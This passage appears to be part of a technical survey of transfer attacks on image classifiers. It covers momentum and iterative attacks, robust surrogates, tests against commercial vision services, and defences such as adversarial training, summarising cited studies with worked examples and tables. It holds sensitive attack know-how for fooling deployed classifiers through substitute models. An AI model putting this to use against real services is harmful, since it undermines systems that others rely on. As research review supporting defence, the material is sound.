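*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) expresses the overfitting idea mathematically. It proves that several small steps produce larger interactions than a single step of the same total size, meaning that the effect of changing one pixel depends more on the changes to others. The small steps also favour directions in which the surrogate's loss curves strongly.

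A quadratic loss shows where this preference comes from. Let λ be the curvature of the loss in some direction, and let the attack follow the gradient itself instead of its sign. After *m* steps of size α, the image has moved in that direction by

((1 + αλ)^*m* − 1) / λ

times the initial gradient. A single step of size α*m* moves it by α*m* times the initial gradient. With ten steps and αλ = 0.1, the small steps go 1.59 times as far as the single one. With αλ = −0.1 they go only 0.65 times as far. BIM therefore puts more of its change into directions in which the surrogate's loss curves upwards, and this is wasted if the target's loss curves differently.

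### Momentum changes the ranking

Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argued that FGSM underfits the surrogate and BIM overfits it. Their attack keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of that total:

*r*ₙ₊₁ = μ*r*ₙ + ∇*L*(*x*ₙ, *y*) / ‖∇*L*(*x*ₙ, *y*)‖₁

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ + α · sign(*r*ₙ₊₁)

The total *r* starts at zero, and μ sets how much of it carries over to the next step. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, gives all gradients equal weight. The attack is ordinary BIM when μ = 0. The best value in their tests was μ = 1, which adds up all the gradients so far.

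In the one-pixel example, momentum with μ = 1 carries the attack through the substitute's narrow region of B. After six steps the attack reaches *a* = 0.4, the same point where FGSM succeeds. If it continues, the newer gradients gradually cancel the old ones and the attack turns back. After ten steps it is at 0.6, where the target predicts A.

Dong and colleagues tested the three attacks on ImageNet classifiers with ε = 16. They used 1,000 photographs that every model had classified correctly, and counted all crafted examples. The table gives averages calculated from their results for four ordinary classifiers. In the last row, the attack averages the logits of three surrogates and targets the fourth model.

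| Test | FGSM | BIM | BIM with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the surrogate itself | 65.4% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| From one surrogate to another model | 28.6% | 24.2% | 52.4% |
| From three surrogates to a fourth model | 40.1% | 57.8% | 78.8% |

With one surrogate, FGSM beats plain BIM in 10 of the 12 pairs, but momentum beats both in all 12. With three surrogates, plain BIM beats FGSM against every target. This is good evidence that plain BIM overfits to a single surrogate, because an attack that must fool three models at once can rely less on the peculiarities of any one. It also suggests that an attacker who has already queried the target could reuse the recorded answers to train several substitutes and attack them all together, without querying it again.

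A momentum-based attack using several surrogate models won both attack tracks of a 2017 contest, according to the organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). By then, the advice to prefer one-step attacks was sound only when the alternative was the plain basic iterative method (BIM).

Momentum may help less on substitutes trained by querying. In Juuti and colleagues' replication on MNIST, described in the previous section, adding momentum to BIM lowered its non-targeted success but raised its targeted success. Their substitute was a small network that classified simple digits, so the result may be due to the task as much as to how they trained the substitute.

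### Step count, step size and random starts

The number of steps can change which attack transfers best. When Dong and colleagues raised it from 1 to 10, plain BIM's success rate against other models gradually fell, while the momentum version's stayed high. They set the step size to ε divided by the number of steps, so one-step BIM was the same as FGSM.

This rule also affects the size of the final change. With ε = 16 and ten steps of 1.6, a pixel reaches its limit only if every step goes the same way. If eight steps raise it and two lower it, it ends 9.6 above its starting value. BIM's perturbation can therefore have a smaller L2 norm than FGSM's under the same L∞ limit. Momentum reduces these reversals, and Dong and colleagues suggest that larger L2 changes may explain some of momentum's success.

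More steps don't always help momentum attacks either. In *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran three of them for up to 100 steps. All three converged within ten, and further steps either didn't improve transfer or made it worse. Comparing attacks after ten steps may therefore favour momentum, while comparing them after 100 may put it at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps instead of reporting it at a single step count.

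PGD's random start is most useful against models trained to resist attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) introduced a random first step in that setting. On an ordinary substitute, the random start may only use up some of the attack's steps.

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compared BIM and PGD on ten ImageNet classifiers, using 100 steps with a step size of 1 and a perturbation limit of 8. That is enough for any pixel to cross its allowed range many times. With this many steps, the two attacks performed similarly, though PGD was slightly worse in most combinations. This makes the large gap between BIM and PGD in the DaST results look even more like a difference in settings.

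### A larger change or a better direction?

FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full amount allowed, so its perturbation has close to the largest L2 norm possible under an L∞ limit. Zhao and colleagues show how much this can distort a comparison between attacks. They crafted examples on a ResNet-50 with a limit of 16, starting from 5,000 photographs that all the models in the table classified correctly. The last column gives the root-mean-square change in pixel value, calculated from the paper's average signal-to-noise ratio.

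| Attack | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.6% | 79.6% | 72.7% | 10.0 |
| Momentum | 55.8% | 85.7% | 78.1% | 14.6 |
| Look-ahead momentum | 66.0% | 92.1% | 87.7% | 12.8 |
| Resizing and padding | 69.8% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 10.2 |

Momentum beats PGD by 5 to 12 points, but it typically changes the image by almost 50% more. The table doesn't show how much of the lead would remain if both changes were the same size. Look-ahead momentum, which computes each gradient a little ahead of the current image, does better than plain momentum with a smaller change. The last attack computes each gradient on a randomly resized and padded copy of the image. It beats PGD by 19 to 26 points while typically changing the image by almost the same amount, so most of that gain must come from a better direction.

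A perturbation in a direction that transfers better can also be more visible. Zhao and colleagues found that almost every transfer attack they tested was more visible than PGD by most of their measures, even under the same L∞ limit.

### Tests on commercial vision services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, compared evaluation attacks on services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. They trained their surrogates on labelled photographs rather than on the services' answers, so the study tests step 5 of a substitute attack without steps 2 to 4. They combined nine attack algorithms with different surrogates and training methods, and sent the services 36,000 adversarial examples for each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying faces as male or female.

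Scoring the object task took some manual work because the services use their own labels and return several for each image. A baseball might be labeled "sports". Mao and colleagues listed acceptable labels for each class and ignored labels below a confidence threshold, 50% for Amazon and Google and 10% for the other two. An example counted as misclassified if none of the remaining labels was acceptable. They divided the number of misclassified examples by the number sent, including any whose original image the service would have got wrong.

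Averaged over all attacks and settings with ResNet surrogates, the object misclassification rates were 23.2% for Google, 19.3% for Baidu, 7.1% for Amazon and 6.4% for Alibaba. The paper warns against ranking the services by these figures, which depend on the ten classes and the lists of acceptable labels.

The next table gives each attack's difference from FGSM in percentage points, calculated from the paper's regressions. The differences are averaged over the services and surrogates. The face results exclude Google, which did not offer that task.

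| Outcome | PGD | FGSM after a random step | Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object misclassified, ResNet surrogates | −7.0 | −7.3 | −12.0 |
| Object misclassified, VGG surrogates | −15.3 | −12.7 | −21.7 |
| Service gives the surrogate's wrong label, ResNet surrogates | −0.1 | +0.3 | −4.7 |
| Female face classified as male, ResNet surrogates | −3.6 | −5.3 | −9.1 |
| Male face classified as female, ResNet surrogates | −2.3 | −3.6 | −5.6 |

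FGSM transfers best when any misclassification counts as success, but it ties with PGD when the service must make the same mistake as the surrogate. The PGD results may really be BIM results, since Mao and colleagues define PGD as repeated FGSM steps and mention no random start. They conclude that the gradient at the original image is probably the most transferable information a surrogate provides. The choice of attack explained 14% to 34% of the variation in their results, while pretraining and changes to the surrogate's training data together explained 1% to 7%.

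Another possible explanation for much of FGSM's lead is that it changes every pixel by the full amount, and their own measurements support this. Across the attacks, the correlation between the perturbation's L2 size and object misclassification exceeded 0.8, while for L∞ size it was at most 0.41. They also tried perturbations that used no gradient, randomly adding or subtracting 0.1 at each pixel until the surrogate made a mistake or they had tried 1,000 times. Google's service misclassified 39.1% of these images, Baidu's 36.7%, Alibaba's 25.4% and Amazon's 16.5%. These rates are well above the averages for the real attack algorithms, though some of those algorithms make much smaller changes.

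The study doesn't separate this effect from the quality of FGSM's direction, which would require matching the L2 norms of all the attacks. Mao and colleagues also say that their ranking applies only to the settings they chose. They ran Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0, the value at which the attack failed to transfer in the two-pixel example, and note that a real attacker might prefer a larger κ.

### Does a larger κ help?

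Raising κ improved transfer between Carlini and Wagner's MNIST networks, but Mao and colleagues got mixed results with four surrogates against Amazon's and Baidu's services. With one surrogate, raising κ from 60 to 200 did not increase the misclassification rate on Amazon's service, and the attack produced roughly a quarter fewer examples. The lost images were probably the hardest to attack, which makes the lack of improvement among the rest more discouraging.

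One reason they offer is that κ depends on the scale of the surrogate's logits, as in the two-pixel example, so they also measured the gap between the two highest class probabilities. Across examples from all the attacks, those with a larger probability gap succeeded more often (*p* = 0.002), while the logit gap had no clear relationship with success (*p* = 0.303).

The probability gap is probably useful for choosing among finished examples, but it does not fully solve the scaling problem. With two classes, a logit gap of κ gives a probability gap of tanh(κ/2), which is 0.46 for κ = 1 and above 0.999 for κ = 10. In the two-pixel example, κ = 1 gives a probability gap of 0.46 both before and after the attacker multiplies the substitute's score by 10, but only the attack on the original substitute fools the target. The observed relationship could also come partly from perturbation size, since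 attacks that make large changes tend to push the image further into the wrong class.

An attacker can avoid the scaling problem by choosing κ separately for each substitute, for example by raising it until the average L2 change reaches a fixed size. This would put Carlini-Wagner on roughly equal terms with BIM. None of the comparisons above did this, so Carlini-Wagner's low ranking in them reflects the use of κ = 0, or the small size of the change, more than the algorithm itself.

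### Measuring the distance needed to fool the target

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon argue in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* that success rate alone is an unfair measure. If the surrogate is hard to fool, any attack that succeeds on it makes a large change to the input, and a large change in any direction will probably fool a weaker target.

They keep only the direction of the perturbation and search along it for the smallest change that fools the target. For each image, let *d*ₜ be the distance the transfer attack needs. Let *d*_w be the distance for a white-box attack on the target itself, and *d*_b the distance for an attack that only queries the target. The score is

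*T* = Σ(*d*_b − *d*ₜ) / Σ(*d*_b − *d*_w)

A score of 1 means the transfer attack needs as little change as the white-box attack, and 0 means it does no better than querying. The score can also be negative.

In the two-pixel example, Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 could have failed because its direction was poor or because it stopped too early. If the attacker extends each perturbation until the target's label changes, FGSM's direction needs an L2 distance of 0.67 and Carlini-Wagner's needs 0.75. Carlini-Wagner's direction needs only 12% more distance, so the attack failed mainly because it stopped too early.

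Maho and colleagues tested 48 ImageNet classifiers on 100 photographs. With the best available source model, BIM and PGD both scored 0.29. DeepFool, a minimum-distance attack that looks for a very small change, scored only 0.03, but another minimum-distance attack scored 0.27. Attacks of this kind can therefore find a direction about as useful as PGD's. The resizing-and-padding attack scored 0.52, so its advantage holds when the measure includes distance.

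An attacker doesn't know the best source in advance. Maho and colleagues' selection method uses 200 queries to estimate which models resemble the target. With sources chosen this way, PGD scored −0.01, BIM −0.03 and the resizing-and-padding attack 0.40. With a randomly chosen source, even the resizing-and-padding attack scored −0.16, worse than attacking the target through queries alone. For BIM and PGD, finding a better source mattered far more than choosing between the two algorithms.

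The score measures how useful a direction is. Computing it requires finding the smallest successful change, which takes a few queries to the target for every image, so it does not predict the success rate of an attacker who sends each example only once.

### Comparing attacks on equal terms

New attacks often look better than they are because of how researchers compare them. Zhao and colleagues note that papers often compare a new attack A combined with an older attack B against B alone, which does not show whether A is better than B. Some attacks average the gradient over several altered copies of the image, while the attacks they are compared with use only one. When Zhao and colleagues gave five such attacks the same number of copies, the oldest, resizing and padding, consistently did best, and the newest did very poorly.

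Li and colleagues found the same problem using their benchmark, TA-Bench. Three published methods of computing better gradients did worse than simple baselines that averaged the same number of gradients over altered images. Averaging was probably responsible for most of the three methods' reported success.

TA-Bench used 5,000 photographs that all ten classifiers had classified correctly. With a limit of 8, BIM lowered the other models' average accuracy from 100% to 91.58%. The best combination lowered it to 42.42%. It used look-ahead momentum and, at every step, added noise, dropped random patches of the perturbation, and resized, padded and shifted the image. Using the original version of momentum instead made almost no difference (42.46%), and adding two more kinds of alteration made the attack slightly weaker.

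A change to one part of the attack can also look useless until another part improves. One method makes backpropagation through the surrogate behave more linearly. On a ConvNeXt classifier, a modern convolutional network, adding this method to plain BIM left average accuracy at 89.05%, slightly worse for the attacker than the 88.32% from BIM alone. Adding it to the best combination of alterations reduced accuracy from 33.64% to 18.81%. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing new methods with a strong attack as well as with plain BIM.

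The choice of images and the way the target processes them also affect transfer. Mao and colleagues found that photographs the surrogate already misclassified gave more transferable examples than other starting images. When Li and colleagues tested BIM examples from a ResNet-50, restoring the targets' normal resizing and cropping raised their accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%, so studies that skip this processing slightly overstate the threat.

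These benchmarks use surrogates trained on data similar to the target's, usually the same training set. A substitute trained on a few thousand of the target's outputs may have much less reliable gradients, so the gains from momentum and altered images may be smaller. For such a substitute, the most informative comparison would use the same L2 perturbation size for every attack, plot success against the number of steps, and count only images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

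## What changes when the substitute or the target is trained to resist attack?

Adversarial training normally defends the target, but an attacker can also apply it to the substitute. A small amount makes the substitute's adversarial examples transfer better to ordinary targets, while a large amount makes them transfer worse unless the target is also robust.

### One input, two labels

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, chooses the model's weights θ to solve

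minimise over θ the average of max *L*_θ(*x* + δ, *y*), with the maximum taken over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *y* is the true class. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, usually PGD. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make the loss low even on the worst perturbation the attack finds.

Adversarial training labels *x* + δ with the true class *y*, whereas adversarial substitute training uses the target's label. On the same inputs, the two procedures therefore differ only where the target is wrong. In the two-pixel example, the target correctly labels (0.4, 0.8) as A, so both procedures change the substitute in the same way. It mislabels (0.4, 0.4) as B, so there the changes differ.

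The table shows the substitute after one training step on (0.4, 0.4), with the same loss and learning rate as before. The third column gives the point where the substitute's boundary crosses the line on which both pixels are equal. The target's boundary crosses that line at 0.525.

| Label used for (0.4, 0.4) | Substitute | Boundary where *a* = *b* | Substitute's label for (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
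| Before training | 3*a* + *b* − 2 | 0.50 | B |
| B, the target's answer | 2.84*a* + 0.84*b* − 2.40 | 0.65 | B |
| A, the true class | 3.24*a* + 1.24*b* − 1.40 | 0.31 | A |

Training the substitute on the FGSM example with the target's answer as the label moves the substitute's decision boundary towards the original image at (1, 1), while training with the true label moves it away. With the true label, the substitute resists the FGSM example, so its prediction differs from the target's.

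This substitute is a worse copy at that point, but it can still be a better tool for the final attack. Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 must now move the input 0.89 from (1, 1) to reach the substitute's boundary, up from 0.63. The resulting example, at (0.17, 0.68), transfers because the target predicts B there. The same attack failed when the substitute was trained on the target's answer. A robust substitute forces a minimum-distance attack to make a larger change, but this can't explain gains for FGSM or PGD, whose budgets are fixed in advance.

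The overlap between substitute training and adversarial training may also matter in practice. In Juuti and colleagues' replication on digits, most FGSM examples failed to fool the target, even with a larger step than they used for training queries. The target must therefore have given most of those queries their true labels, so the substitute received some adversarial training by accident. This might be one reason why synthetic queries improved transfer much more than they improved the substitute's agreement with the target, though Juuti and colleagues did not test it. If the target is robust, it gives nearly all such queries their true labels, and the two procedures are almost the same.

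### How much robustness helps a surrogate?

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, compared ResNet-50 surrogates trained on ImageNet with L2 adversarial budgets from 0 (ordinary training) to 5. The final attack combined momentum with randomly altered and smoothed gradients. It perturbed each of 1,000 photographs over 300 steps, within an L∞ limit of 16/255, to get it classified as a randomly chosen wrong class.

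The table gives targeted success rates for two versions of this attack, one that lowers the usual cross-entropy loss for the chosen class and one that raises that class's logit. The first two rows are averages over eight convolutional networks. ViT is a transformer that processes an image as a set of patches, and CLIP matches images to written descriptions.

| Target and loss | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
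|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, cross-entropy | 12.8% | 53.5% | 61.2% |
| Convolutional networks, logit | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| ViT, cross-entropy | 0.8% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| ViT, logit | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP, cross-entropy | 0.1% | 2.4% | 19.9% |
| CLIP, logit | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by only about a fifteenth of one brightness level. Yet adversarially training the surrogate with this budget raises average attack success on the convolutional networks by 29 points with the logit loss and 41 with cross-entropy. By comparison, changing the loss on an ordinary surrogate adds 30 points.

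Springer and colleagues put the best budget for training a surrogate against convolutional targets at about 0.1. With the logit loss, 0.1 works better than 1 on all eight networks, but with cross-entropy, 1 works better on six of them. The best way to train a surrogate therefore depends on the attack used to evaluate it. Transfer fell at still larger budgets, and the whole effect was smaller on CIFAR-10.

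Against robust targets, by contrast, attacks succeeded substantially more often as the surrogate became more robust. Adversarial examples from the ordinary surrogate hardly transferred to networks trained with a perturbation budget of 3.

Springer and colleagues explain these results in terms of features, the patterns in an image that a network responds to. An ordinary network may rely on some fragile features that other networks don't use. Slight adversarial training would remove some of these, while heavy training would also remove fragile features that ordinary targets do rely on.

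In one experiment, researchers altered 990 photographs so that the surrogate's last internal layer responded to each as it did to a different photograph, using ten photographs as goals. They measured how similarly another network responded to the altered image and the goal by taking the cosine between its two responses. For an Xception network, the average cosine was 0.462 with an ordinary surrogate. With surrogates trained to resist attack, it was 0.594 at a training budget of 0.1 and 0.404 at a budget of 5. For ViT, the corresponding averages were 0.066, 0.206 and 0.086.

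The peaks lie close to the budgets at which the ordinary attack transferred best. But this test is also a transfer attack, aimed at an inner layer instead of the label. It shows that the effect extends to the target's inner layers, but doesn't fully explain why slight robustness produces it.

### Smoothness and gradient similarity

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) propose that two properties change in opposite directions as the training budget grows. The first is smoothness, which they measure by the largest eigenvalue σ of the loss's Hessian with respect to the image. This is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most, so a smaller σ means a smoother model. The second is gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's loss gradient and the target's.

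Adversarial training lowers σ because its loss is the ordinary loss plus the largest increase possible within the budget. If the image sits at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero and the increase is roughly

½σε²

Minimising the total therefore penalises curvature, and the penalty grows with the square of the budget. On a smoother surrogate, the gradient at the original image stays useful further along the attack's path.

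The same training gradually makes the surrogate's gradient less similar to the target's. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate learning from perturbed images while an ordinary target learns from natural ones. In their measurements, smoothness rose quickly at small budgets with little loss of similarity. At larger budgets, smoothness hardly increased, but similarity kept falling.

They looked for the same effect in other kinds of training. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another and mixes the labels accordingly. Input Jacobian regularisation penalises logits that change quickly with the pixels. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours weights near which the training loss also stays low. The table gives the success rate of non-targeted PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255, averaged over four ordinary targets per data set. ImageNette is a ten-class subset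 of ImageNet.

| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.1% | 27.1% |
| CutMix, strongest setting | 19.1% | 7.9% |
| Adversarial training | 86.9% | 58.1% |
| SAM | 97.1% | 52.1% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 94.1% | 69.8% |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 98.4% | 77.3% |

SAM beats Jacobian regularisation on CIFAR-10 and loses to it on ImageNette, although Jacobian regularisation gives smoother models on both, so smoothness alone can't predict the ranking. Gradient similarity between models helps to explain what smoothness doesn't. The gradients of an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 had an average cosine similarity of 0.141. Training the ResNet with CutMix lowered it to 0.036, while SAM raised it to 0.196 and SAM with Jacobian regularisation raised it to 0.219.

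Across the surrogates, attack success correlated with gradient similarity at 0.59 to 0.92, depending on the target and the attack's budget, and with smoothness at 0.41 to 0.77. Together, the two accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success. Smoothness mattered more with larger attack budgets, as expected if it keeps the gradient useful over a longer path. Success correlated with the surrogate's accuracy at −0.26 to 0.29, but this may understate accuracy's importance, because Zhang and colleagues kept it within a narrow range.

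The correlations do not prove causation. They are also of limited use to an attacker, because an attacker can measure a surrogate's smoothness but not its gradient similarity to an unknown target. Zhang and colleagues work around this by comparing surrogates with one another and choosing training methods that produce surrogates whose gradients are similar to those of many others.

They also sent ImageNette examples to three commercial services, with these non-targeted success rates:

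| Service and attack budget | Ordinary surrogate | Training budget 1 | Training budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 8/255 | 9.4% | 9.6% | 7.8% |
| Baidu, 8/255 | 30.0% | 38.2% | 22.2% |
| Alibaba, 8/255 | 18.6% | 35.0% | 15.6% |
| Amazon, 16/255 | 13.4% | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Baidu, 16/255 | 53.8% | 60.4% | 53.4% |
| Alibaba, 16/255 | 52.2% | 82.6% | 60.0% |

The smaller training budget gives the best result in every row. The larger one does worse than ordinary training at 8/255, but at 16/255 it does better on two services and almost as well on the third. The amount of robustness that helps evidently depends on the size of the final perturbation.

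Zhang and colleagues say these results contradict those of Mao and colleagues, who found no strong link between adversarial training and transfer to commercial services. The disagreement may arise partly because an effect that rises and then falls with the training budget could be hard to detect in a regression that pools different budgets.

### Does better generalisation make a better substitute?

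An adversarial example has to work on a model that the attack has never seen, much as a classifier has to work on images it has never seen. Wang and Farnia, in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, try to connect the two. They score an attack by the loss it would cause to the classifier best able to withstand it:

*T*(δ) = min over classifiers *f* of the average of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ(*x*, *y*)), *y*)

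Here δ is a rule that assigns a perturbation to each image and its class. If even the best classifier in a large family has a high loss, the attack should transfer to the whole family. The attacker can calculate the score only on available images, so Wang and Farnia ask how much the score can differ on new ones.

They prove a limit on this difference that depends on the spectral norms of the substitute's layers. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch an input. Smaller norms give a tighter limit, which suggests restricting them during training. Their experiments on image classifiers support both this and stopping training early. Early stopping also fits the diffusion-model study described earlier, where transfer peaked early in training.

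The theorem limits only the gap between two scores, not how high either one is, so an attack could do equally badly on old and new images. The proof also assumes a smooth substitute, so it can't separate the effect of generalisation from that of smoothness.

Zhang and colleagues argue that smoothness causes the better transfer. Restricting the spectral norms also restricts the gradient with respect to the image, which would improve transfer whether or not the substitute generalised better. Their strongest evidence comes from data augmentation, where the settings that left the smallest gap between training and test accuracy gave the worst transfer.

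The pattern was similar for transformers. A version of ViT trained with SAM had 80.2% accuracy on ImageNet, against 84.5% for the standard version, but PGD examples made with it fooled each of the six targets more often, by 11 to 32 percentage points. SAM was not the only difference between the two versions, because only the standard one had extra pretraining and heavy augmentation.

Another explanation treats the substitute as one of many plausible models. In Bayesian learning, the training data determine a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best set. An attacker can sample several sets of weights from this distribution and look for a perturbation that fools all the resulting models. Zhang and colleagues cite *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), by Li and colleagues, as evidence that this substantially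 improves transfer.

Other theoretical work treats SAM as an approximation to Bayesian learning. Zhang and colleagues therefore speculate that one SAM-trained model may act like a collection of models, which would explain why its gradients are similar to those of so many other models.

### A target that hides its gradient

A target trained only on FGSM examples can appear far more robust than it is. Such training replaces the inner maximum of the min-max objective with the one point that FGSM finds. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* points out that the model can then lower its loss either by becoming robust or by gradient masking, which means bending its loss surface around each image so that FGSM steps in a harmless direction.

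A target can resist attacks that use its own gradient but still be fooled by one that uses a substitute's. Suppose a target classifies a one-pixel image with value *a*, predicting A when its score is positive and B when it is negative. The score is *a* − 0.5, except in a narrow band around *a* = 1, where it falls slightly as *a* rises. Starting from *a* = 1, FGSM on the target with ε = 0.6 follows this misleading slope up to 1.6, where the target still predicts A. An ordinary substitute has the score *a* − 0.5 everywhere, so FGSM on the substitute moves down to 0.4, where the target predicts B.

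The next table shows error rates for one MNIST network before and after training on FGSM examples, with ε = 0.3 for the attacks.

| Attack | Ordinary training | FGSM training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the network itself | 81.8% | 3.7% |
| FGSM on the network itself after a random step | 81.8% | 17.1% |
| FGSM transferred from another network | 55.8% | 29.3% |

The defence nearly halves the errors caused by transferred examples. But a defender who tested the network only with attacks based on its own gradient would expect a 3.7% error rate and could face 29.3%. FGSM reached about 25% of the loss that a strong iterative attack found before the defence, and close to 0% afterwards.

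Training a network to resist attack does not always cause gradient masking. One MNIST network with dropout on its input pixels made more errors on its own FGSM examples (11.6%) than on any set transferred from another network (at most 8.9%). Randomly dropping pixels probably made the training examples more varied.

A network with a masked gradient is also a poor surrogate. On ImageNet, adversarial examples from an ordinary Inception v3 gave an Inception v4 target an error rate of 39.2%, compared with 31.1% for examples from an Inception v3 trained with a one-step attack. However, the training budget was large, which could have reduced transfer by itself, so this result doesn't establish that an attacker who wants a slightly robust surrogate should train it with PGD.

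Ensemble adversarial training uses surrogates for defence. The defender crafts some of the training examples on other, fixed networks, so the model being trained can't weaken them by distorting its own gradient. For Inception v3 on ImageNet, this lowered the error rate under the worst transfer attack tested from 40.8% to 33.4%, but raised the error rate on unperturbed photographs from 22.0% to 24.2%.

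### Transfer attacks against stronger defences

Training on iterative attacks gives much better protection. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images and a perturbation limit of 4/255. It counts an attack as successful if it changes the target's predicted label, whether or not the original prediction was right.

One of the strongest transfer attacks was large geometric vicinity (LGV), which continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate, saves copies along the way and attacks them together. The paper's headline result is that a defence published in 2020 cut LGV's success rate from 87.39% to 2.17%. This comparison seems to mix two architectures, because the first figure is for an undefended ResNet-50 and the only model with the 2020 defence in that experiment was a smaller ResNet-18. In a separate test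 on ResNet-50 networks with and without the defence, the success rate fell similarly, from 90.11% to 2.92%.

The defended ResNet-50 still had many adversarial examples. AutoAttack, a standard suite that attacks the model directly, succeeded 43.84% of the time, and the query-based Square Attack succeeded 16.05%. The transfer rate was low because an ordinary surrogate gives the wrong directions for perturbing inputs, so the low rate is weak evidence that the target is safe.

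A defence that ranks well under AutoAttack can also be relatively weak against transfer attacks. One model that Djilani and colleagues tested combines a robust network with an ordinary one to preserve accuracy. It ranked second on the leaderboard they used, but several transfer attacks succeeded against it more often than against older models with plain adversarial training. They suggest that attacks built on ordinary surrogates exploit the model's ordinary network.

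An attacker can respond by using robust surrogates. The table compares them with non-robust surrogates for three attacks. GHOST randomly alters the connections inside one surrogate so that it behaves like many, and BASES uses the target's outputs to weight several surrogates. Swin-L is a highly robust transformer.

| Target and attack | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, LGV | 87.39% | 81.34% |
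| Ordinary ResNet-50, GHOST | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, BASES | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| Robust Swin-L, GHOST | 0.53% | 8.16% |
| Robust Swin-L, BASES | 1.26% | 12.55% |

Robust surrogates lowered average success across all attacks by 35.19 points on the ordinary target and raised it by 6.42 points on robust targets (6.49 in the paper's introduction). The BASES comparison also differs in the number of surrogates, with ten ordinary networks but apparently only two robust ones. LGV was an exception, as its success fell little on the ordinary target and did not rise on robust ones. Djilani and colleagues suspect that LGV's extra training at a high learning rate undoes the surrogate's robustness.

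The loss on ordinary targets is compatible with Springer and colleagues' results, because these surrogates were far more robust than the ones that helped in their tests. Matching the surrogate's training to the target's helps with some kinds of training but not others. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, it raised non-targeted success from 22.49% to 69.56% against an adversarially trained VGG-16, but lowered it from 79.49% to 54.57% against a VGG-16 trained with CutMix.

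### Can ordinary training settings protect a target?

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, so Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, examined whether a defender could get some protection from settings that every training run already needs. They varied the target's learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attacked each target with a transfer attack using ten surrogates and with Square Attack using 500 queries per image, both with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

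Lowering the learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness to Square Attack by up to 28%. A search over all the settings found compromises that helped against both. The best came from distributed training, in which several models learn from separate parts of the data and average their logits.

Zimmer and Karame explain the conflict through smoothness. A low learning rate tends to settle on weights where the training loss is sharply curved, and this curvature carries over to the loss as a function of the image. For an attack that queries the target, more curvature can mean that a smaller change is enough. If *c* is the increase in loss needed to change the label and *g* is the gradient at the image, the change needed is at least

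*c*/‖*g*‖ − 2σ*c*²/‖*g*‖³

With *c* = 0.5 and ‖*g*‖ = 1, this minimum is 0.45 for σ = 0.1 but only 0.25 for σ = 0.5.

They argue that attacks transfer less well to a sharply curved target because its gradients are less like those of the surrogates. They support this with an upper bound on the probability of transfer, but the bound only partly fits the argument. If gradient similarity stays the same, more curvature in the target raises the bound, so the argument holds only if similarity falls enough to compensate. Their measurements show that similarity does change with the learning rate, and the attack results do not depend on the bound.

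Smoothness also can't fully explain how well a target resists transfer. Adversarial training makes targets smoother, which on this account should leave them more exposed, yet it reduced LGV's success by almost 90 points. Demontis and colleagues' analysis could reconcile these findings, because transfer also depends on the size of the target's gradient and its angle to the surrogate's. Adversarial training can change both along with the curvature.

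Zimmer and Karame trained all ten surrogates with default settings. An attacker who can query the target could instead train a substitute on its answers, and the substitute might pick up some of the target's unusual gradients. It is still an open question whether a low learning rate would protect the target in that case.
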